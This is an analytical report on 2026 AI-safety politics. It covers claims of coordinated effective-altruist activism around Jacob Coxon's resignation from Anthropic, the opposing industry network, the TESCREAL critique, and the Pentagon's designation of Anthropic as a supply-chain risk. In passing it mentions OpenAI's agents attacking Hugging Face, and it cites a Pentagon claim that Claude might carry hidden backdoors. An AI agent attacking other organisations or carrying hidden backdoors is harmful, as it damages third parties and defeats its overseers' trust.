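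Later investigations examined the same kind of tie, and one shows how misleading such a tie can look. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes how Ben Buchanan went from CSET to advise the Biden White House while Georgetown continued to pay his salary. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month, according to the Examiner's documents, so Open Philanthropy was apparently not paying a White House adviser, even though it funded almost all of CSET at the time.

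The charge has since spread to journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a polemic against Tarbell, says the centre pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports, and places fellows at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and The Guardian for up to two years. The Dossier concludes that the money "purposefully shapes" coverage. It offers a motive and a payment, but showing an effect would require comparing the fellows' work with that of colleagues on the same beat. Tarbell's grants could also affect coverage by helping to determine which stories a newsroom can afford, even if they don't change how those stories are written. The Dossier also quotes the line at the end of such articles that names Tarbell as a funder, which undercuts its suggestion of secrecy.

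### Jacob Coxon's resignation

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, critics started looking for organisers within a day. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that three advocates reposted his announcement in its first 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Max Nadeau, who works on AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, was the fourteenth person to repost it. In 2022 Coxon had received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, Coxon replied, "Not at all."

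Coxon gave a fuller answer in the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He said he had decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified what he said. That is hard to reconcile with "Not at all", unless he thought Baier was asking only about the decision to leave. His critics were right to press him on it.

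Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has spent decades trying to build AGI and has little sympathy for people who want it stopped, inferred a longer plan. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he portrays Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the labs to change them from inside and then chose his moment to go public. He cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London residential college for people interested in technology and politics, which had reportedly received money from two EA funds. Goertzel puts the scholarship at $20,159, following the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, but admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point". His evidence for the plan itself is advice from 80,000 Hours, which has encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

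Coxon has long been interested in AI risk, and read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school. But at OpenAI he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, and this work makes models more capable. A friend tried to talk him out of it, arguing that it might endanger the world, but Coxon stayed. A former colleague, Will DePue, remembered him as a "normal researcher". Someone sent to restrain the labs would hardly have spent his time there making their models stronger. Coxon had probably worried about AI for years, took an exciting job anyway, and eventually decided to leave it.

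The reposts also don't explain why Coxon's announcement spread so far, though coordination may have given it a start. Safety advocates had promoted warnings for years without anything like this response. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced a breakthrough in mathematics, so people outside the industry were more willing to listen.

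### A map and a timeline

Later in September a blogger called DataRepublican announced a map of the effective altruism network, her biggest project so far. In a post the night before its release, she credited another writer, Kevin Bass, with tracing the money to nonprofits such as METR. Most of the post is about philosophy. She argues that effective altruists treat extinction as "negative infinity", so that any nonzero chance of it outweighs everything else and they never have to explain how AI would kill anyone. She infers that they often accept coercion, and perhaps feel bound to stop AI "by any means necessary".

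This attributes to the whole movement a kind of reasoning that its own philosophers dispute, and it leaves out the constraints that MacAskill put in his definition of effective altruism. DataRepublican also says that effective altruists would welcome circular funding and conflicts of interest as "the desired outcome", so almost any fact about their finances would confirm her theory. Her argument that nobody can meaningfully calculate the value of the distant future is better, but it is an objection to longtermism and has no bearing on whether two nonprofits are working together.

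Maps of donors and recipients will show a network behind almost any cause, because organisations in the same field tend to share funders, staff and board members. DataRepublican, in *Archive*, lists earlier investigations into the networks behind protests in Newark and opposition to a media merger. A cluster on a map is a good place to start looking for coordination, but it does not establish that coordination exists. DataRepublican's own interest is partly commercial. In *Introducing Data_Republican's interactive map*, DataRepublican (2026) said in August that no grant had funded her map of anarchist blogs, and advertised a forthcoming book.

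The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made a more specific claim in October 2026. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown imposed by the government. It builds its case on personal ties and a sequence of events:

- In late July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, and two members of Congress introduced AI bills two days later.
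- On 28 July, about 1,300 lab employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode.
- On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an investigation of the attack.
- Coxon resigned two weeks later, and on 12 September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

Some of the ties are substantial. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy. Encode took money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report on the attack, used to work at Coefficient Giving, one of Redwood's largest donors. Readers of a report billed as independent should know about these ties.

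Other ties are much weaker. The Review repeatedly cites accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which anyone can open, and reports that Redwood's founder once dated Caroline Ellison, who went to prison over FTX. It also counts a Guidelight leader's work at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to EA, though a decelerationist would be unlikely to work at an institute that promotes technological progress.

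The timeline doesn't show premeditation. Each step followed something that had just become public, as it would if people were reacting to the news. Nobody could have planned the campaign from the start without knowing that OpenAI's agents would attack another company, and the Review itself calls the attack "a standalone cybersecurity incident". The Review has a stronger case about the resignation. Coxon posted from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers, 18 minutes after The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him. He had clearly planned the announcement with the newspaper, as people with a story to tell often do, and some advocates probably knew it was coming. But the interview was already public when they reposted him, so even the speed of their reposts doesn't prove that they knew.

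### The network on the other side

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, turned the accusation on those who made it. Tyler Johnston is not a neutral observer, because he runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that launched on the Effective Altruism Forum with a plan for "shining a spotlight on the least responsible AI companies".

Johnston used AI tools to search Twitter for keywords, collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting attacks on AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time and spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

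Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to one another, to the AI industry or to the White House. They belonged to an overlapping set of organisations:

- Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political advocacy;
- Leading the Future, Brockman and Andreessen's super PAC;
- Innovation Council Action, another advocacy group affiliated with the industry;
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors;
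- the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts and which has ties to Innovation Council Action.

These ties are as real as the ones between METR and Coefficient Giving. Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI is close to the super PAC, complained to the New York Post of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", but he works within a network too. The donors' interests differ in that Andreessen Horowitz would profit from lighter rules, whereas Moskovitz, who has also invested in Anthropic, told Politico that he would put any returns back into philanthropy.

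Johnston has weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign than of ties to the industry. He searched for posts that made these attacks and picked out accounts that promoted them, so he can't tell what share of all the criticism came from the industry. He also can't show how many readers it persuaded. The spike could easily have happened without a plan, because a post with more than 170 million views will prompt many people to respond at once. Some of the most active posters, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties, and a few critics were on the left. Simultaneous posts are no more proof that Sacks's friends were following orders than that Calvin and Kokotajlo were.

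Johnston had found stronger evidence of coordination eight months earlier. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) identified suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, who all opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips from China. People who react separately to the same news often post on the same day, but they seldom choose the same words. Still, similar posts don't show who organised them or whether anyone was paid.

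In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode. A subpoena can reveal more about who is behind a group than a map of donors can, because it can produce emails and grant agreements. It also forces a small organisation to spend time and pay legal fees, whatever the documents contain. That October, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly questioned the motives of some safety advocates in the same week. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that safety groups saw the two men's allegations as an attempt to intimidate critics. A company may reasonably ask whether a rival is paying its opponents, but the groups had reason to worry about a subpoena from a company they were trying to get regulated.

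### What a grant can show

Funding is evidence of coordination when it comes with signs that people agreed on what to do, such as instructions from the donor, a grant that specifies the message, or identical wording. Coordination is often harmless, and every joint letter requires some, but it is fair to complain when the organisers hide it. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that effective altruists set up Humans First and presented it as a grassroots movement. The group recruited conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to the cause of restricting AI. If the allegation is true, the group's supporters were misled about who started it, but Bannon's dislike of AI companies would be no less genuine.

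To show insincerity, a critic would need evidence that someone's beliefs followed the money, or that they said something different in private. Coxon's case suggests the opposite. He was reading Bostrom years before the scholarship, and by the usual account he left Anthropic two months before his equity vested. That equity was probably worth far more than $20,000. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A company using fear as marketing would be unlikely to have a senior employee say this. Mowshowitz, who sides with the safety advocates, adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that labs discourage current staff from discussing existential risk, which they would have no reason to do if fear were good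 for sales.

The same standard applies to the accelerationists. Andreessen praised faster technology in writing well before he helped found a super PAC. He has also made his living from technology for decades, so his beliefs have long matched his interests, and outsiders can't tell which came first. His donations show what he wants, but not that he privately thinks AI is dangerous.

Many funding ties show neither coordination nor insincerity. Foundations usually look for people who already agree with them, so groups that share a donor may have held the same opinion before they were funded. Some ties aren't relevant to AI. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* lists millions of dollars that Open Philanthropy gave to criminal justice groups, through a programme that the funder's spokesperson said ended in 2021. Conservatives may dislike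 Open Philanthropy for those grants, but they have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control.

Proof of coordination or bad faith would not settle that question either. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* describes the ideas of effective altruists and rationalists as largely absurd and expresses concern that so many people who warn about AI hold them, but it rejects the conclusion that "AI is fine".

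Money can still distort a debate between sincere people, because it determines who can afford to argue full-time. Disclosure helps readers allow for this, but the two networks differ in how much they disclose. Anyone can look up Tarbell's funding to the dollar, while the donors to Alliance for the Future are secret. The safety side isn't fully open either. Goertzel could not confirm the size of Coxon's scholarship because the foundation's records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public.

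## The criticism from AI ethics, the left and pause campaigners

Many people who attack effective altruism and AI safety don't want AI built faster. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, accuse the movement of helping to start the race to AGI and then drawing attention away from what AI already does to people. Writers on the left object to its closeness to wealth. Some pause campaigners think it has been much too kind to AI companies. Most of these critics also dislike accelerationists, and some want to slow AI far more than a typical effective altruist does.

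### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the risks of large language models. Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. In 2023 they began using the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that, in their view, drive the pursuit of AGI, and in April 2024 the journal First Monday published their full argument. Torres explains the seven in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, roughly in the order in which they appeared:

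| Ideology | What its followers want or expect |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Re-engineering people into "posthumans" with much longer lives and greater abilities |
| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation; this was the first name of the organised transhumanist movement |
| Singularitarianism | A moment when technology outruns human understanding, perhaps because AI improves itself |
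| Cosmism | Merging with machines, uploading minds and remaking the universe |
| Rationalism | Better reasoning, as practised in the circle around LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Doing the most good with money and careers |
| Longtermism | Protecting future generations as a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres worked from the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In outline, the argument runs:

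1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other ideologies grew out of it or share its communities.
2. Followers expect technology to bring utopia, and many also think that AGI could destroy humanity instead.
3. Rich sympathisers have given the bundle tens of billions of dollars, which has encouraged much of the research towards AGI.
4. By presenting AGI as a safety problem, companies can pose as humanity's protectors while they build it, and avoid answering for the harm their products already do.

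The last step relies on the same argument that gives a cautious company a reason to race. If AGI is coming anyway, careful people should build it before careless people do, and they have more reason to hurry if the danger is greater.

Gebru and Torres also have an engineering objection, which is the best part of their case and doesn't depend on the link they draw between transhumanism and eugenics. Engineers can test a tool when they know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do anything. Gebru and Torres therefore call such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe" and ask researchers to build tools with a defined purpose instead. Developers can still test a general model for particular dangers, as AI safety researchers do, but they can't be sure they have thought of every danger.

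### Whether the bundle descends from eugenics

Early eugenicists, starting with Francis Galton, wanted to breed better people by encouraging some to have children and stopping others. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation. They treat TESCREAL as an example of this second wave.

There is good evidence for the link to transhumanism. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Truthdig also has more recent evidence, including an email Nick Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Torres, who found the email, says that Bostrom apologised for using a slur but did not withdraw the claim. Bostrom has also listed intellectually talented people having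 too few children as an existential risk.

The link to effective altruism is much weaker. A former member told Vox that EA leaders had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120. If that is accurate, some leaders judged people in an ugly way, but it doesn't show where the movement came from. EA's founders started from Singer's argument for helping distant strangers, which doesn't involve ranking anyone by intelligence.

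A movement's ancestry is also weak evidence of what its members believe now. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, goes further, claiming that racism, ableism, sexism and similar attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Offensive remarks by a few prominent people can't establish how widespread an attitude is among thousands of engineers. Most transhumanists would also leave enhancement to individual choice, whereas the first eugenicists wanted to control who reproduced. Torres acknowledges the difference by calling transhumanism "liberal eugenics". Parents might still feel pressure to enhance their children, but that is a different wrong from forced sterilisation.

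Whom the criticism covers depends on the meaning of "TESCREAList". Torres first defines the word as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later in the article as anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven. Because longtermism grew out of EA, a longtermist effective altruist meets the looser definition without believing anything about posthumans. Torres's examples include both William MacAskill and Elon Musk, though Musk never joined EA.

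Several critics have attacked this looseness. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who want a left-wing futurism, called the whole argument a left-wing conspiracy theory. That goes too far, because Gebru and Torres are describing overlapping ideas and communities, which don't require a secret plan. Some of the overlap is clear. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, were both active in the Extropian movement before they became leading figures in the debate over existential risk.

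The most careful reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to EA. Brennan accepts that the concept picks out assumptions common in Silicon Valley, such as that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would notice similar shared assumptions among Republicans and Democrats, who agree about voting and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres attributes all the assumptions behind a conversation to everyone who joins it. Quite a few effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

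### Whether the bundle drives the race

The claim that the bundle helps drive the race needs separate evidence, because a movement can have a shameful ancestry and no influence. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want to make money, but calls the bundle "no less integral" to the race than profit. The evidence in Truthdig is mostly about founders and early funders. For example, Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, and Sam Altman has remarked that "galaxies are indeed at risk".

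Beliefs like these could well explain why someone would fund AGI before it had any customers. They explain much less about what happened after chatbots began to sell, because by then companies had an ordinary commercial reason to compete. They also explain less about the Chinese companies that are competing, since TESCREAL is a theory about Silicon Valley. Torres returned to the subject in Truthdig after Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI, claiming that the bundle "sparked the race to build AGI in the first place". That is easier to defend than the claim that the bundle still matters as much as profit.

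It is incomplete even as an account of the beginning. The philosopher Seth Lazar complains that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Researchers already hoped to match human intelligence in the 1950s, some three decades before transhumanists had an organised movement.

In its simplified guide to the paper, Globaia notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. That is fair to individuals, but it makes the theory harder to test. If engineers can advance these ideologies without believing in them, the ideologies' influence must lie in what founders and funders chose to pay for, and a critic would have to show that they would have chosen differently without that influence. Although fear of extinction may have led some founders to try to build AGI first, it led Yudkowsky to ask for a global ban.

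### A family dispute

Torres describes the quarrel between e/acc and longtermists as a family dispute, and adds that such disputes can be vicious. Like e/acc's founders, leading longtermists accept that machines might replace humans, provided the machines are conscious. Bostrom counts replacement by unconscious machines as an existential catastrophe, and Guillaume Verdon, e/acc's co-founder, wants to "spread the light of consciousness to the stars". Torres writes in Truthdig that the main practical difference is that Verdon puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero or close to it. For a while, Andreessen's Twitter profile called him a "TESCREAList", a label that covers both groups.

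The resemblance doesn't predict how members of the bundle will behave. Ben Goertzel, whose *Cosmist Manifesto* makes him its clearest cosmist, agreed with effective altruists about the far future, but in 2026 he accused them of planning Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Molly White reaches a similar conclusion in Citation Needed, where she argues that both movements let their members justify nearly any course of action, and that both assume AGI is coming soon. She sees them as new names for old Silicon Valley habits.

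### Wealth and calculation

*Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), an interview with Torres in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, separates the duty to help others from "the effective part", the question of where the money should go. White mostly criticizes the effective part. She says that people can excuse a great deal once they turn messy human problems into equations, such as taking a well-paid job at a weapons company to fund charity, or hiring a cleaner to protect valuable working hours. She also cites MacAskill's advice against boycotting sweatshops, which he bases on the claim that sweatshops benefit people in poor countries.

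Brennan answers part of this criticism by pointing out that 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against harmful jobs. Brennan also argues that work at Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, is useless at worst, and that if someone is going to earn millions by correcting share prices slightly faster, the money may as well buy medicine for poor children.

MacAskill's claim about sweatshops may be true if the alternative is no job. A socialist would want to compare the job with a better-paid one, and ask what law or trade union could bring that about. EA's usual method is poorly suited to that question, because nobody can reliably estimate the effect of a donation to a labour movement. So effective altruists can compare charities soundly and still leave out the kind of change the left cares most about.

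White also asks where to find the billionaires whose new philosophy convinced them that their fortunes were indefensible. She mentions that prominent effective altruists spent £15 million on a manor house in Oxford for conferences, though she concedes that others live modestly and give away a large share of their earnings. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna partly answer her question, but they still decide where their money goes, and many people on the left see that power as the problem.

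### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

White makes the best-known complaint, that companies benefit if they can persuade everyone that AI might soon kill or cure them, because fewer people will then ask about badly paid data workers, biased algorithms or artists' rights.

Some prominent people do rank the problems this way. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, cites both remarks. But a person can think one problem is worse than another without taking attention away from the lesser one.

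Silva and Oduro provide some evidence about research. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025, from titles and abstracts. If safety had displaced ethics, the share of ethics papers should have fallen as safety grew. Overall, it rose:

| Papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
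| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) |

Safety's growth did not shrink ethics research, which nearly quadrupled. Safety may still have crowded out some ethics papers at the large technical conferences, where Silva reports that ethics fell to 4.2% of papers. Ethics might also have grown faster if safety had not been competing for the same researchers. The counts do not measure grants or politicians' time, and the paper's broader claim that safety shifted political attention away from present harms relies on other people's work.

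Legislators also seem able to address more than one subject at a time, since California's legislature passed SB 1047 in the same month as its bills on election deepfakes. If Matthew Adelstein is right about what most people worry about, warnings of extinction haven't displaced public concern about present harms.

Despite this evidence, critics can still argue more modestly that safety researchers neglect certain people. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract, and only 8 mention race. About 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva acknowledges that part of this gap comes from the method. It classifies work on social bias as ethics unless the researchers treat the bias mainly as a problem of highly capable systems, which excludes most papers about race from the safety category.

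It is harder to explain away that only three of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in the language of safety. The models recorded this separately for each paper, whichever group it was in. The 254 include papers that found that filters for toxic language and hate speech, and some training meant to align models, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A safety team that reads only safety papers could easily miss these findings.

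The same neglect appears in the labs' safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to measured capabilities. In most of them, discrimination doesn't trigger any safeguards, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it. Companies may deal with discrimination under other policies, but those won't necessarily stop a release.

The paper is also some evidence against the view that the field is obsessed with the apocalypse. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) cover scheming, control, biological risk or tests for dangerous capabilities. Nearly three-quarters concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Conference papers are an incomplete record, because much of the safety community works outside universities. Concern about extinction may still have distracted AI researchers from present-day problems, but few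 of them have published on it.

### Too friendly to the labs

AI ethics researchers say that EA talks too much about extinction. Holly Elmore, of the campaign group PauseAI US, instead says that it was too friendly to the companies causing the danger and supplied them with staff.

Plenty of evidence supports her, including 80,000 Hours' career advice and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Coxon's work on making OpenAI's models more capable also fits her complaint much better than it fits Goertzel's theory about him.

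Effective altruists who defended sending people to the labs could say that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, and that a lab without them would be worse. That is plausible for researchers who look for dangerous behaviour, but less so for engineers who train the next model, because their replacements would have to be much more reckless for their presence to make a difference. Elmore also has an interest in the dispute, because a pause campaign needs recruits and donors, and people who already fear AI are the obvious ones to ask. Her charge also assumes that outside pressure would have achieved more, which nobody can check by looking at who took which job.

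### Where these critics meet the accelerationists

Accelerationists and AI ethics researchers both say that warnings about extinction serve the companies that issue them. Both also think that a few rich donors have too much say over AI, and distrust longtermist calculations about trillions of future people.

Critics of AI safety disagree about the effect of its warnings. David Sacks says that Anthropic spreads fear to get regulation, while Gebru and Torres say that talk of extinction helps companies escape responsibility. California's SB 53 lends some support to both claims. It placed new duties on the largest developers, with Anthropic's support, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such talk only helps companies escape responsibility. But those duties concern catastrophic risks, and a company could fulfil all of them while its model discriminated against job applicants.

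They also want opposite things. Andreessen's list of names for the enemy includes "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", so he would be unlikely to welcome Gebru as an ally against effective altruists. Elmore wants training stopped, and would regard both light regulation and better bias audits as beside the point. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and once called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", according to Brennan, who acknowledges that this may overstate Torres's view. Even Yudkowsky seems to want superintelligence built eventually. Taken literally, "decel" fits Torres better than it fits most of the effective altruists Torres criticises.

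## How the US government took up the label

The Trump administration's main complaint about AI models in 2025 was that they were "woke". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Later that year President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only AI systems that "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith 2026) objects that the administration treats any correction of a model's biases as ideology and its own preferences as neutral. In December David Sacks called state bills against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling".

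These attacks were aimed at the concerns of AI ethics researchers like Timnit Gebru and had little to do with effective altruism. But the order went beyond rhetoric by making a model's built-in values a reason for the government not to buy it. A few months later, the Pentagon used similar reasoning against Anthropic.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI directs weapons without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the military used the model.

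For a long time the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, didn't treat Anthropic's two limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two limits.

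On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put such a term into every AI contract. The order came under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In his new AI strategy, Hegseth asked the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Albergotti (2026) reports in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* that this sentence worried safety advocates, including some at Anthropic. Hegseth also said publicly that he wouldn't use models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and a person familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that he meant Anthropic's.

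Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, traded draft contract terms with Dario Amodei from December to March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without.

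Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic and Amodei, "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism,'" had tried to strong-arm the military. He mocked the company's "defective altruism", declared it a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do business with it.

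Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed within days. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced they were ending all use of Anthropic's products, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company "ASAP".

Anthropic has ties to effective altruism through some of its early staff and funders, but the label describes this dispute poorly. Limiting government surveillance is a civil liberties cause. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it considered Claude too unreliable to direct them. That is an engineering judgement and doesn't depend on any view about future generations. Nate Soares, who fears human extinction, told Albergotti that a superintelligence that wanted to wipe people out wouldn't need conventional weapons.

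Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers and a group of Catholic theologians among those that filed briefs for Anthropic. TechNet and Chamber of Progress also filed briefs for the company, although both had opposed California's AI safety bills.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

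The government's main argument is that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and did not choose Anthropic. Hegseth said the decision belongs to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

As an example of what such a veto might look like, Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, company leaders said the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, since the alternative was no exception at all. But an officer can't reasonably wait for a company to answer the phone during an attack, so the proposal explains why the department distrusted the arrangement.

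Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a more measured version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

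Michael also told CNBC in March that Claude has a "different policy preference" baked into it, citing the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out the model's ethics. If contractors in the supply chain relied on Claude, he said, soldiers could end up with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection". The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* takes the interview as proof that the designation was ideological. Michael said the designation was "not meant to be punitive". A model that resists weapons work might do it badly, but he gave no example of a faulty product.

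Amodei replied that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wanted the limits partly because Claude could not yet direct weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. He also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers never considered, so a use could be lawful only because the law is out of date. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

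That offer is a good answer to the charge of a veto. A company that declines a job can't stop it while others are willing to do it, and Hegseth said that the department had "many other vendors". The answer is weaker where the military already depends on the product, because a supplier that is hard to replace has some power over its customer, even if it doesn't want any. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In September the department was still moving the last tenth of its classified AI work to other systems.

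The obvious remedy is for the department to buy from another company, and nobody disputes its right to do so. The democratic argument doesn't justify making a company that supplies the army with tents stop using Claude for its accounts. It also leaves out Congress, whose members are elected too. If surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, Congress could update it, which would be a more legitimate way to settle the matter than a company's terms of service or a department's reading of "lawful".

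### Two laws and two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two separate laws. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
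| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The government's written case in California was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's post. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Anthropic's staff testified that the company can't reach a model once the military has it, and the government offered nothing to rebut them. By the summer its lawyers had largely abandoned the claim and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

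Lin thought the government's conduct showed it didn't believe its own warning. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Michael also wrote in the memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which sounds more like a grievance than a security flaw.

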